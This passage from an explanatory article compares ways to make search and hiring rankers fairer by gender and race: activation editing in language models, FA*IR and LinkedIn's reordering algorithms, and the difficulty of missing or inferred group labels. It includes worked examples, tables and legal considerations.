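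Karvonen and Marks tested a counterpart for ordinary models. At each layer, a model represents a word in its context as a vector. The researchers averaged these vectors over invented texts about women and about men, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of gender. They found a direction for race in the same way. If v is a vector, u is the direction with length 1, and b is the midpoint between the two groups along it, the edited vector is:

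v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

If the men's average position along the direction is 3 and the women's is 1, the midpoint is 2. The edit moves every vector to 2 along this direction and leaves the rest of each vector unchanged.

In four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, this edit always reduced the gap in interview rates to less than 2.5 percentage points, and usually to less than 1. It also worked when the only hint of race was a candidate's college. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points. The models were making yes-or-no hiring decisions, and ranking documents may be harder. For the query "women in agronomy", a ranker has to distinguish biographies of women from other biographies, so a search engine would have to switch the edit off for such queries.

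### Reordering the finished list

The third approach reorders the ranker's output without changing the ranker. *FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) proposed an algorithm that guarantees a minimum number of members of a protected group, such as women, in every top part of the list. The operator chooses a target share p and a significance level α. For each top part, the algorithm calculates the probability of having that few women or fewer if each place went to a woman with probability p. If the result is α or lower, that part needs another woman.

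Let p be 0.5 and α be 0.1. The first three places can all go to men, because the probability of this happening by chance is 0.5³ = 0.125, which is above α. The probability of four men in a row is 0.0625, which is below α, so the list needs one woman by rank 4. By the same test, it needs a second by rank 7 and a third by rank 9.

Suppose a ranker scores ten male agronomists above ten female ones, so its top ten contains no women. FA\*IR rebuilds the list as follows:

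1. Ranks 1 to 3 go to the three highest-scoring men.
2. Rank 4 goes to the highest-scoring woman.
3. Ranks 5 and 6 go to the next two men.
4. Rank 7 goes to the second woman.
5. Rank 8 goes to a man, rank 9 to the third woman and rank 10 to a man.

Three men drop out of the top ten. Women get 23% of the exposure, well below the target of 50%, because FA\*IR adjusts the ranking only when the shortage of women is unlikely to be due to chance. Testing many positions raises the risk of rejecting a fair list, so Zehlike and colleagues correct for this by lowering α, which makes FA\*IR more lenient still. For a list of 40, this moves the first required woman from rank 4 to rank 5.

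*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes a stricter method from LinkedIn. A group must fill at least its target share of the first k places, rounded down to a whole number. With a target of 50% women, the list needs at least one woman by rank 2, two by rank 4 and so on. The table compares the methods, and its last column assumes that every man deserves a relevance grade of 3 and every woman a 2.

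| Top ten | Women's ranks | Women's exposure | nDCG if all are equally relevant | nDCG if the men are more relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | None | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FA\*IR | 4, 7, 9 | 23% | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| LinkedIn's method | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 45% | 1.00 | 0.85 |

How much reordering reduces relevance depends on whether the original scores were right. If the ranker underrated women, reordering does not make the results less relevant. But if the relevance grades contain the same prejudice as the ranker, an evaluation will show a loss that did not occur.

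In Zehlike and colleagues' tests on lists of people, such as students sorted by exam score, nDCG never fell below 0.98. Despite this high average, some individuals lost many places. In the exam data, FA\*IR raised women's share of the top 1,500 from 49% to 57% with almost no change in nDCG, but one man dropped 365 places.

A method that LinkedIn tested with real recruiters nearly tripled the number of searches with representative results. The company found no statistically significant change in its business metrics and introduced the method for all users of its recruiting service. The trial is stronger evidence than a simulation, but it predates instruction-tuned rankers, and business metrics do not measure whether the most suitable candidates got interviews.

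Sinhababu and colleagues report a much larger loss of relevance when FA\*IR reorders a language model's ranking. On Fair 2022, FA\*IR raised AWRF to 0.722, but its nDCG was 0.374, compared with 0.569 for GPT-4o-mini without reordering. On Touché, its AWRF was 0.462. The reported settings, a p of 0.2 and an α of 0.1, cannot explain the drop in nDCG. Under those settings, the probability of a top ten without women is 0.107, which is above α, so FA\*IR would not require any women in the top ten. The printed settings may be wrong, since a p of 0.2 is outside the range the researchers say they searched. The way they handled articles without a gender label could also have caused the drop. The result is therefore weak evidence about how much FA\*IR reduces relevance.

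Reordering can also control which documents reach the generator in a RAG system, as Tikoo and Zhao and colleagues showed.

### Missing, wrong or forbidden labels

The main objection to reordering is that it requires knowing each candidate's group. Wikidata provides this for most biographies, but a recruiter may have no record of it. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (Ghosh, Dutt and Wilson, 2021) points out that social and legal barriers can prevent companies from collecting this information about applicants for jobs or credit.

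Some companies guess people's groups from names, addresses or photographs instead. A single wrong guess can reduce women's exposure. In the example above, suppose the system labels one of the ten men as a woman. He outscores all the women, so FA\*IR gives him the place at rank 4 and leaves the women only ranks 7 and 9. Their exposure falls from 23% to 14%, while the system's own check still counts three women.

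Ghosh and colleagues tested this problem with another version of LinkedIn's algorithm on lists of chess players, company founders and horse riders. They compared correct gender labels and crowdworkers' judgements of race with guesses from software that used names or faces. For the chess players, all the rankings based on guesses were much less fair than those based on the better labels, and one was less fair than the original list. The software behind that ranking had labelled 15 White men and two Asian men as Hispanic and three Hispanic men as White, so the correction left Hispanic men less represented than before. Relevance scores hardly changed, so nobody would have noticed the problem from them. The researchers advise against using guessed labels unless they are extremely accurate.

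Another approach is to use probabilities instead of definite labels. The method in *Fair Ranking with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2022) sets limits on the expected number of people from each group in the top places. Three people who each have a 40% chance of being a woman count as 1.2 women, whereas a system that assigns everyone to the more likely group would count none. This avoids some errors, but the probabilities must be accurate, and the actual number of women in any one list may still miss the target. Ghosh and colleagues consider fairness on average more acceptable for online dating than for hiring.

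Another option is to ask people directly. This avoids guessing, but only people who fit the available answers can benefit, so a form with only two genders excludes everyone else. People may also have good reason to fear that their answers will be misused. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that if people are reluctant to answer, a company should question whether to rank them by algorithm at all.

A company can also reorder candidates without labelling them by protected attribute. The 2024 paper *Fairness in Ranking: Robustness through Randomization without the Protected Attribute* proposes a randomised method for this. Varying the order sometimes puts lower-ranked people near the top, but it cannot guarantee any group a particular share of those places.

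Whether a company may use group labels for ranking is a separate legal question. Where the law forbids treating applicants differently by group, accurate labels do not make reordering lawful. Elsewhere, the law may require a minimum share for a group. Zehlike and colleagues cite Spain, where women must make up at least 40% of political candidates in larger voting districts. They let the operator choose the minimum share, p, which can come from a law or a voluntary commitment.

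### Requirements, costs and control

| Approach | What it needs | Main costs | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness instruction | Access to the prompt | Uneven results, sometimes less fair | Whoever writes the prompt |
| Example ranking | Past queries and group labels for the example documents | A prompt about twice as long | Whoever supplies the examples |
| Backpack ranker or edited model | The model's weights, plus word pairs or invented texts that show the attribute | Some accuracy, and information that certain queries need | Whoever runs the model |
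| Reordering | Group labels for the candidates and a target share | Possible loss of relevance, and lost places for some individuals | Whoever publishes the final list |

Of these approaches, only reordering can guarantee a group a share of the places, provided that the labels are correct and the candidate pool contains enough members of the group. It also works with a rented reranker. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* notes that the effect of reordering is easy to see, because anyone with the lists from before and after can check which documents moved.

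Changes to the prompt or the model are harder to check. The inverted examples shifted exposure even though the instruction was only to rank by relevance, so an auditor who read the instruction alone would miss a biased example. An edit inside the model does not appear in the prompt. To measure the effect of a change, an outside auditor would need access to the system with and without it.

Reordering is the most practical choice for searches of Wikipedia biographies, where gender labels are nearly complete. A recruiter without reliable labels has fewer good options. Editing the model has produced the best results so far in hiring tests, but it requires an open model, and Karvonen and Marks tested it on accepting or rejecting candidates, not ranking them.
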